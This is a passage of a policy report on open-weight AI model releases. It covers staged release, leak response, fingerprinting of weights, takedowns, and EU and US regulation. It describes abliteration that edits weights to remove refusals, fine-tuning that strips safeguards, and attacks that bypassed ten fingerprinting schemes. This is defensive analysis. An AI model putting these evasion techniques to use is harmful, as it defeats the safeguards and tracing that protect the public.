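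### What the delay achieved

The delay gave some defenders early access and everyone else two weeks' notice. It also made caution about releasing weights more respectable among Chinese developers. Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it in the autumn, and DeepSeek wrote release tiers into its policy, though neither was necessarily following Z.AI's example.

There is much less evidence that it made the published weights safer. If Z.AI used the time to strengthen the model's refusals, Anthropic's tests suggest that it had little success. The model card covers the model's capabilities but includes no safety test results, so outsiders cannot tell from it what the security partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result.

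Two weeks was also short compared with the time others needed for an assessment.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 0 | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and the delay |
| About 28 August | 14 | Planned publication of the weights |
| 17 September | 34 | CAISI's assessment |
| 29 September | 46 | Anthropic's assessment |
| 29 October | 76 | AsiaOne reports Irregular's results |
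| 30 October | 77 | Assessment by Japan's AI Safety Institute |

All four assessments became public after the decision was irreversible. If Z.AI had given CAISI or another independent institute full access on 14 August and waited five weeks, it could have had an outside opinion before publishing the weights. Z.AI may have had reasons not to share unreleased weights with a US government body, but it could have chosen an institute in another country. The framework it later co-wrote recommends an outside audit for a model that exceeds the best closed models and standardised tests for one that equals them. On Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 equalled the best closed models at finding flaws.

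Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Suppose Z.AI's partners had reported 1,000 serious flaws, and maintainers repaired 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each week. About 900 would have remained after two weeks, and about 420 after 17 weeks. Real repair rates vary enormously, but a delay meant to protect users has to be long enough for maintainers to make the repairs.

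A longer delay would also have had drawbacks. Glasswing's members had been working with a comparable model since April, so further waiting would mainly have helped defenders outside that group, but many of those defenders also stood to gain the most from free weights. Rivals were not going to stop, so a year's delay would have been mostly wasted. The evidence favours waiting a month or two, rather than two weeks or a year, and making publication conditional on an independent assessment.

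### Evidence to collect at each stage

A release stage is useful only if its results can change the next decision. Before each stage, the developer should write down what it hopes to learn and what result would make it stop. The table lists suggested evidence to require before each step towards open weights. Many developers will skip the gated download stage.

| Next step | What the developer should have first |
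|---|---|
| Vetted partners, in a sandbox | Its own tests of a version without refusals; a written list of results that would halt the release |
| Public hosted access | The partners' findings in writing; evidence that its filters and account checks withstand people trying to beat them; warnings sent to the owners of vulnerable software |
| Gated download | A reason why these recipients need their own copies; an estimate of the chance of a leak and of the harm that would follow |
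| Full publication | An independent assessment with full access to the weights; tests of the safeguards after fine-tuning; repairs to the most serious flaws the model can find; an up-to-date comparison with other open models |

A developer can learn only certain things from each group of users. Vetted security firms can report what the model can do and how useful it is for defence. But the developer chose them for their good conduct, so even if none of them attacks anybody, it cannot infer how criminals would use the model.

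With public hosted access, the developer can for the first time observe users it did not select, including some who mean harm. It can count attempts at misuse, see what people ask for and learn which of its threat models were wrong. But these users face filters and risk losing their accounts, and the most careful criminals may wait for the weights. Records of hosted use will therefore show less misuse than occurs after publication, and a developer should treat the recorded amount as a minimum.

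The length of a stage matters as well. Suppose hosted users attempt a serious attack about once a month on average, at random times. There is a 61 per cent chance of seeing no attempts in two weeks, so two weeks without one would prove little. The developer would have to keep the stage open for three months to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt, even assuming it would recognise the attempt.

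Ending a stage once the necessary evidence has been gathered is better than ending it on a date chosen beforehand. Z.AI announced the length of its delay before the partners had finished their work, which suggests that it expected them to find nothing that would take long to fix. But waiting for conditions to be met could delay a release indefinitely, because a maintainer might never repair a flaw, or a developer that would rather not publish could keep asking for more tests. Most of this problem can be solved by setting a review date, when the developer either publishes or explains which condition the model has not met.

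Outsiders should be able to see the conditions and the results, apart from details that would help an attacker. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for releasing models in tiers, with access widening as a developer demonstrates safety. They report that the industry was far from this in mid-2025. Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. With no common standard, a less careful rival may publish first while a developer waits for good evidence. Even then, the developer will have used the time to warn the owners of vulnerable software, whose repairs also protect against the rival's model.

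## Preparing for leaks and misuse before release

Z.AI knew two weeks in advance when GLM-5.3's weights would become public, but a developer gets no such notice of a leak. A developer should therefore have a plan ready before giving a copy to even one partner. Tse and colleagues cite proposals that developers prepare emergency response plans, but don't say what the plans should contain. The senators were more specific in their letter to Meta, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. They asked how Meta had tracked "the distribution, repurposing, and end use of LLaMA", including fraud against users of Meta's own platforms, and requested the documents. A company can answer such a request properly only if it was keeping records before the leak.

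### Who decides, and on what evidence

One named person should have the power to stop further downloads at any hour, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This person should not be the manager in charge of the launch, who has a reason to hope that reports are false alarms. The plan should state what triggers each action.

| What happens | What the developer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports a leak without proof | Saves the post and the files, pauses new downloads, checks whether the files are real | Incident lead |
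| The files prove to be the model | Warns defenders, tells the other recipients, sends takedown notices, looks for the source | Incident lead, with lawyers |
| Somebody publishes a version without refusals | Tests it and compares the result with the worst-case tests | Head of safety |
| Reports show a new kind of serious misuse | Tells likely victims and other providers, and repeats the risk assessment | Head of safety |
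| New tests put the model over a red line | Stops handing out copies, asks hosting sites to withdraw theirs, publishes a warning | Chief executive |

The contact list should include recipients, hosting sites, the defenders named in the threat models, and any regulator to which the law requires a report.

The developer should also record who received which copy and when, and keep a hash of every file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. If the copies carry secret marks, the developer should store the list of marks away from the weights. A thief who took both could remove the marks, or make a leak look like another recipient's fault.

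### Tracing a leaked copy

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, a 2024 paper on marking text, explains tracing with the example of a film sent to reviewers before its release. The distributor makes a different combination of small edits to the scenes in each reviewer's copy. If the film appears online, the combination shows whose copy it was.

A developer can do much the same with a model's answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on secret pairs of prompts and answers. One recipient's copy might answer a question about what to plant beside a shed with "quinces" and another's with "hollyhocks". The prompts read like ordinary questions, so a leaker can't easily filter them out. To choose an answer, the method ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the most likely words that together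 account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The answer is unusual but still sensible, so learning it hardly changes how the model otherwise behaves.

The researchers put 24,576 prompt-response pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful, and the pairs persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier methods could add a few hundred at most before the model got noticeably worse. Having many pairs matters because whoever runs a suspect copy can record the developer's test prompts and block them, so each pair may work only once.

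A leaked copy can be traced even if it has lost some of its marks. Suppose each recipient's copy has 100 secret pairs, and a leaked copy still gives 60 of one recipient's answers after retraining. In the researchers' tests, the original model gave a secret answer with an average probability of 1.4 per cent, so a copy without these marks should match only one or two of the 100 answers. Their formula for a false match uses a much more cautious figure of one in three for each pair. Even so, the chance of 60 matches is at most exp(−2 × (60 − 33.3)² ÷ 100), which is less than one in a million. If the developer checks the leaked copy against 40 recipients, the chance of wrongly matching any of them is still below one in 30,000.

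Recipients who work together are harder to catch because they can compare their copies, find prompts that produce different answers, and suppress those marks. Nasery and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that adding more marks makes this evasion harder. But the developer can't generally expect to identify more than one member of such a group, because the group can always leak one member's copy unchanged.

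A match identifies which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. A customer's employee leaked Miqu, and a recipient may also have had its copy stolen. The developer should ask the recipient to preserve its access logs before accusing it.

### What modification does to the marks

Developers can watermark text with a secret rule. Each time the model picks a word, the rule sorts the possible words into two groups and makes the model slightly prefer one. If the groups are equal, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 from the preferred group. It would contain 130 or more by chance less than once in 50,000 times. Because anyone who runs the weights can leave the rule out, the developer of an open-weight model has to train the preference into the model.

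Such a preference can fade when a model is fine-tuned or merged, meaning its weights are combined with those of another model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, a 2026 study, addresses both problems. With its method, the watermark was more detectable in merged models than in the fine-tuned models that went into them, without reducing quality before merging. This helps when hobbyists merge models for reasons other than removing the watermark, but it helps less against a forger, who can rewrite the text or use an unmarked model.

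*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) combines the two ideas by watermarking a model's answers only on one subject or in one language, such as French. The owner can then test a suspect service with any French question. The signal gets stronger as the answer gets longer, and detection doesn't depend on any single memorised word surviving.

Other fingerprints require no mark. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) record how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer as it processes text, and store the pattern in less than 0.3 megabytes. They report that the pattern survives fine-tuning, merging, trimming and compression. It can show that an altered model descends from a particular original, but not which recipient leaked it, because the unmarked copies are identical. The tester also needs the weights,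 because someone using a model through a website cannot see its internal activity.

| Mark | What it identifies | What the tester needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | An exact copy of a file | The file | Any change, including conversion to another format |
| Secret prompts and answers | One recipient's copy | Permission to send prompts | Blocked prompts, heavy retraining, recipients who pool copies |
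| Text watermark | Text from a marked model | A long enough text | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging |
| Internal pattern | The model's ancestor | The weights | Attacks its designers did not foresee |

Claims that fingerprints are durable deserve the same suspicion as similar claims about other safeguards. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks against ten recent fingerprinting schemes and completely bypassed all ten while keeping the models useful. Tang and colleagues' newer method withstood attacks adapted to it, but they ran those tests themselves. Fingerprints are easy enough to add that they are worth including, and recipients who know about them may take more care. But a traced copy is just as dangerous as an untraced one, so a developer should not lower its estimate of the harm from a leak because of them.

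### Meta's takedown notices

Meta relied on takedown notices after LLaMA leaked. On 20 March, a contractor sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to the code-sharing site GitHub. The notice named one repository, llama-dl, and stated that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub published the notice the next day, so most of the delay was the 17 days between the leak and the notice.

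A Hugging Face staff member posting as osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page carrying the model to be removed. The site was investigating and asked both Meta and the page's owner to comment publicly. This is fairer than removing 403 repositories on the belief that most of them infringe, but it takes longer.

Neither notice could remove the BitTorrent copies, so Meta could at best make the model harder to find for people who look only on well-known sites.

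The legal basis was also shaky. Meta described itself as the owner of the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights, and called the distribution either copyright infringement or "improper/unauthorized use". The broad wording may reflect doubt about whether copyright covers model weights, since it normally protects what a person creates and weights are set by a training program. A developer that shares weights privately should have a contract that forbids passing them on, so that it has a claim against the leaker even if a copyright claim fails. But the contract does not bind a stranger who finds the files, and a notice to a hosting site may still depend on copyright.

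### Stable Diffusion 1.5

A publisher that withdraws its model can't remove it from circulation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway made in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported on LAION-5B, an index of billions of online images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report that the group found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in the index. The group's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, refers to hundreds of known images, a narrower category. The group also called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

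LAION withdrew its index immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, but the model stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites a count of over 6 million downloads in the month before its removal. If earlier months were similar, the model was downloaded tens of millions of times between the discovery and its removal, though one person's software may have made many of those downloads.

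Runway removed the model days after David Evan Harris, the former Meta manager, asked why it was still available. Some accounts credit Hugging Face, which hosted the model, but Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken the model down. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests Harris's question had some influence, but Runway did not confirm this.

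The model soon reappeared on the same site. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file identical to Runway's, preserved for testing and older software, and lists 1,098 fine-tuned descendants. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another mirror. Civitai, a rival hosting site, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would act only on evidence of misuse. Lloyd Richardson, who works for Canada's hotline for reporting child sexual exploitation online, had predicted that the model would stay in circulation, saying, "We can't take that back." Two years later, in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that it was still circulating widely.

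Runway could have prevented some of this by checking the training images before release. Withdrawing the model was still worthwhile, because many people download whatever is on the best-known page, but Runway would have done more good by withdrawing it in December instead of waiting until August.

### What remains visible after release

Developers can't observe private copies, but many altered versions are public. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a wider definition and found more than 11,000 uncensored models. It mapped which models on sites such as Hugging Face were derived from one another and which datasets they shared, then used a small set of known uncensored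 models to train a program to recognise others.

A developer can search for its own model's descendants in this way and test the most popular. Outsiders already do some of this work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial by Tech Against Terrorism that found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models. The number of uploads is a poor measure of misuse, because one enthusiast may upload the same model in ten sizes, and many people want an uncensored model for harmless purposes such as writing crime fiction.

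Tse and colleagues also suggest monitoring comparable hosted models for misuse. If a provider catches a gang using its service to write fake invoices in Portuguese, people with downloaded copies of the developer's model may well be doing the same, and banks in Brazil and Portugal should be warned. This depends on providers sharing what they see, ideally through a common warning system. The developer also needs a public address for misuse reports and someone assigned to read them.

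### What hosting platforms can do

Once a model's weights are out, the sites that distribute them control the easiest way to get them. These sites can require uploaders to name the model they started from, check the identity of people who download the riskiest models, and take down versions made for abuse. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative, so sites should automatically apply the original terms to derivatives.

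Rebecca Portnoff of the child-safety organisation Thorn has proposed that companies share hashes of misused models, as they already do for abuse images. She told O'Brien and Hadero in 2023 that nobody was doing this yet. Shared hashes would catch identical copies on many sites but are easy to evade. For example, Comfy-Org's page offers both Runway's exact file and a version converted to a more compact number format, and a hash of the first would miss the second. To catch converted copies, sites would also need to compare the models' weights or behaviour.

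Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can do more to limit misuse because they see the requests. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, their filters and account bans would cover many users, but not a well-funded group that runs the model on its own machines.

### Warning defenders early

The most dependable measures work no matter who has the model. If the model is good at hacking, the developer can use it to search widely used software for flaws and report them privately, as members of Project Glasswing did. Programs that anyone can reach over the internet should come first. If a repair will take months, the software's operator can often disable the faulty feature or put it behind a login in the meantime.

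For biology, Tse and colleagues mention mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The manufacturer compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and refuses or investigates any match. This could stop someone who has learned from a model how to build a virus but still needs the DNA. Screening fails if the buyer disguises the order or finds a manufacturer that doesn't screen. Before release, the developer could work with screening companies to find out whether orders based on its model's advice would get through.

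Banks and email providers need less technical warnings that explain what scam messages written with the model look like and how cheaply a gang could produce them. A warning can leak too, so it should describe what the model can do and leave out working attacks. Weights shared only with selected partners may leak at any time, so defenders should be warned before the first partner gets a copy.

### A leak on the first day

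Suppose a developer has given a model with strong hacking skills to 40 security companies, and each company's copy contains 100 secret pairs. Somebody then finds the weights online.

| Time | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | The duty officer receives a BitTorrent link, saves the post, and downloads the files to an isolated machine with uploading switched off |
| 09:30 | The incident lead pauses all downloads and asks the 40 companies to preserve their access logs |
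| 10:30 | The hashes match nothing on record because the uploader compressed the model, but its answers to test questions show that it is genuine |
| 10:45 | Software maintainers and national cybersecurity agencies receive the warning prepared before release; maintainers publish the repairs they have ready |
| 11:30 | Lawyers send notices to two hosting sites; the torrent stays up |
| 12:15 | The leaked copy gives 83 of one company's 100 secret answers and no more than three of any other's; the lead telephones that company |
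| 15:00 | The developer announces what leaked, what it can do, and that nobody can recall it |
| 17:00 | The company finds that an intruder copied the files from a contractor's account, and closes the account |
| 18:00 | The lead assigns someone to search for altered versions every day and keeps downloads paused |

The developer sends the warning before it knows whose copy leaked, because defenders have to make the same repairs whichever copy it was. If the secret prompts had identified nobody, the developer would also have to search its own systems for a theft, and could not safely resume sharing with any of the 40 companies until it found the source.

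## What laws and official guidance require

A developer can usually publish a model's weights without anyone's permission. As of December 2026, the European Union and California require some developers to assess the risks first, and New York will from 1 January 2027. All three set thresholds that many open-weight models fall below. The United States, Britain and China have other official guidance on releasing weights, but it is mostly voluntary.

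### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules normally cover models that can produce language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Offering a model in the EU, whether as a download or through an API, counts as placing it on the market, wherever the developer is based.

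Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count.

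Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so one can estimate whether well-known models exceed the threshold. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, an eighteenth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it. Because the threshold measures computation rather than danger, an efficiently trained model can be very capable and stay below it. The strict duties apply to such a model only if the Commission uses its power to designate it.

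### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. To qualify, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model "without monetisation". It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

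These conditions exclude many models that people call open. LLaMA's non-commercial licence would probably not have met them. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and Alibaba seek a share of revenue from outside companies that host their models, which could also disqualify those models from the exemption.

The open-source exemption excuses developers from transparency duties, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. Waiving those duties makes sense if anyone can inspect the model, but inspection doesn't stop people from misusing it. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page accordingly states that openness and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law and guide its interpretation.) Another recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu,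 explains that the authorities want early notice of planned open releases because it may be harder to make a model comply once the weights are out.

People who modify a published model seldom take on its developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines require this only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals with a day of fine-tuning takes far less, so under the Act it falls to the original developer to consider such changes before release.

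### Assessing risk and protecting weights

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Testing is needed particularly before the model first goes on the market (European Commission, *Recital 114*).

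The European Commission's *Recital 115* page advises developers to consider accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and theft when they design their security, and suggests securing the weights. This is the closest the Act comes to the senators' first question, though it does not call for an estimate of how likely a leak is.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must do so in some other adequate way. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few developers with the most advanced models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

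The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The company's general safety framework must be approved at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Signatories must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which the framework by Tse and colleagues leaves out.

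The Code has no separate chapter for open weights, but several of its rules are harder to meet when anyone can modify the model. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could. If those misusers can fine-tune the weights, the testers must do so too, which makes worst-case testing part of the assessment. Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, gives the full text.

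Signatories also have to leave a safety margin for flawed tests, safeguards that people get around, and improvements made after the assessment. Outside evaluators normally have to take part, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is only ten business days.

Until the weights are public, a signatory must protect them against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. It does not name states, but the signatory must consider any other attackers it expects. The signatory must also keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored.

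The Code exempts a model from these security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk, since thieves gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. But the Code doesn't specify whether the model must be less capable in every field. A model that is weaker overall but better at virology should not qualify, so a careful signatory would compare the models field by field.

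A signatory acting in good faith may send its full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, up to 15 business days after release, provided it sends an interim report without delay. This concession suits hosted models much better than open ones. The interim report has to justify the decision to release, but the AI Office could receive the detailed test results three weeks after an open model's weights have spread.

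#### Reporting a leak

If a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights by an unauthorised person, it must report this within five days. It has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

The Code defines this removal as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". This covers a hacker, but it may not cover an approved recipient who posts a copy online, as seems to have happened with LLaMA, because that person was authorised to have the weights. A signatory would still be wise to report such a leak, since the authorities could read the rule broadly and defenders need the warning as much as they would after a hack.

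The Code also asks signatories to check sources beyond their own records, such as police and media reports, and suggests monitoring code repositories and public forums. These outside sources matter most after an open release.

### EU enforcement so far

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, require safety measures and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, though withdrawal cannot remove copies already downloaded. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

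Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for high-risk AI systems as December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against general-purpose models still started on time. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content, which matters to anyone releasing or hosting an image model.

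So far, the European Commission has enforced the AI Act's rules for model developers mainly by asking them questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical talks with developers its first tool of choice. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, is probably the better source for the date.

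Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter asking the EU to check what companies declare about themselves. The letter's request is reasonable because the strictest duties currently depend largely on the companies' own statements.

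### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 would fall below it. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

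A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

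SB 53 lets the company choose its own tests and limits. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by a poorly supervised model, or loss of control of the model. The definition excludes ordinary fraud and sexual abuse imagery.

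The law is stricter than many developers' policies about which risks a company can disregard. A company can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, such as in textbooks, but not if the only public source is another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), such as a rival's model with open weights. This prevents a series of small increases in risk from becoming the baseline for the next release.

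The rule on stolen weights is much weaker. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer does not have to report a leak as theft before it hurts someone, when a warning would be most useful. Once a theft qualifies, the developer has 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

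The law also treats some gated downloads differently from public releases. Giving a model to outsiders to use, modify or copy normally counts as deployment, but giving it to them mainly to develop or evaluate it does not. A company that shared weights with researchers for evaluation might therefore not have to produce a release report, even if it expected the weights to leak.

### New York's RAISE Act

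Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and information about each new model, and it uses much the same computing and revenue thresholds.

The main difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident sooner, within 72 hours. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

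Many summaries still describe the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before it was amended. That version prohibited a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required companies to report the theft or accidental release of weights if the incident showed an increased risk of such harm, even if no injury had occurred. The amendments removed the prohibition and largely adopted California's definitions, which made the two states' laws more consistent but replaced a more useful rule on leaks.

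Federal action could override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 for a federal AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### US guidance since 2024

The most direct official advice on open weights came in July 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions on future models. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of the risks, and to act if the marginal risk became too high.

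The NTIA wrote its report under an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured openness more strongly than the NTIA's report did. It encouraged open-weight models and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models, including Chinese ones. CAISI's evaluations, such as its assessment of GLM-5.3, continue part of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted.

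The US government has also become more willing to intervene. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Commerce Department used export-control powers in June to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and later restricted an OpenAI model. Webster calls the effort to control access "somewhat confused". Both models were hosted, so the companies could still limit access to them.

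*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the more practical document for developers. It advises them to anticipate misuse before building a model, plan for theft, measure the risk of misuse, release the model only when they have dealt with that risk, and respond to misuse afterwards. NIST's AI Safety Institute prepared the second draft, which was issued in January 2025 and was still unfinished when the administration changed. That June, the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned towards national security and commercial competition. The draft is still a sensible checklist, but developers don't have to follow it.

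### Britain and China

Britain has no AI law that requires a risk assessment before an open release. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, contributes research and tests, such as work on filtered training data and estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Developers can use this work to choose safeguards and judge how long a delay would help, but the institute cannot require them to do either.

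In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and replaced it with version 2.0 a year later. According to Tse and colleagues, it advises developers of open-source models to work more closely with open-source communities, disclose risks, state prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. The framework is guidance and sets no test that a model must pass before its weights become public.

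China's binding rules mainly cover AI services offered to the public within the country, so a company that hosts a model there faces much more regulation than one that only publishes the weights abroad. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has replaced TC260's earlier security requirements for public-facing AI services.

Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop open releases and has so far chosen not to. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech in July 2026 but also called for security and controllability. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investment and prestige. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons might change the government's decision, though officials could respond with better safeguards instead of a ban. They may also expect any new danger to appear first in US models, leaving time to act,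 but that would be a risky assumption if Chinese models are only a few months behind.

### The requirements compared

The table leaves out the NTIA, British and Chinese documents because they give developers few specific instructions on these points. The EU columns describe the rules for models with systemic risk.

| Subject | EU AI Act | EU Code (voluntary) | California, and New York from 2027 | NIST draft (voluntary) |
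|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Required | Full assessment, with a report to the AI Office | Large developers publish their method and a summary of results | Recommended |
| Worst-case testing | Adversarial testing, with no set method | Testers match the likely misusers, by fine-tuning if necessary | Left to the developer | Recommended in general terms |
| Leak risk | A recital mentions leaks and theft | Considered as a source of risk | No estimate required | Recommended for theft |
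| Weight security | Adequate protection | Protection against insiders and capable criminals until publication | Developers publish and follow their own practices | Recommended |
| Publication of safety findings | Not generally required | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and assessment summary | Recommended |

### How companies perform in practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a grade in each area. The institute averaged the experts' grades on the US scale, where an A is 4.0.

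| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The four companies that failed on risk assessment are all known for publishing weights. The risk assessment category covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promises, so the result suggests that assessment was weakest where developers had the least control after release. Mistral signed the EU Code but came last overall, so signing is weak evidence of good practice.

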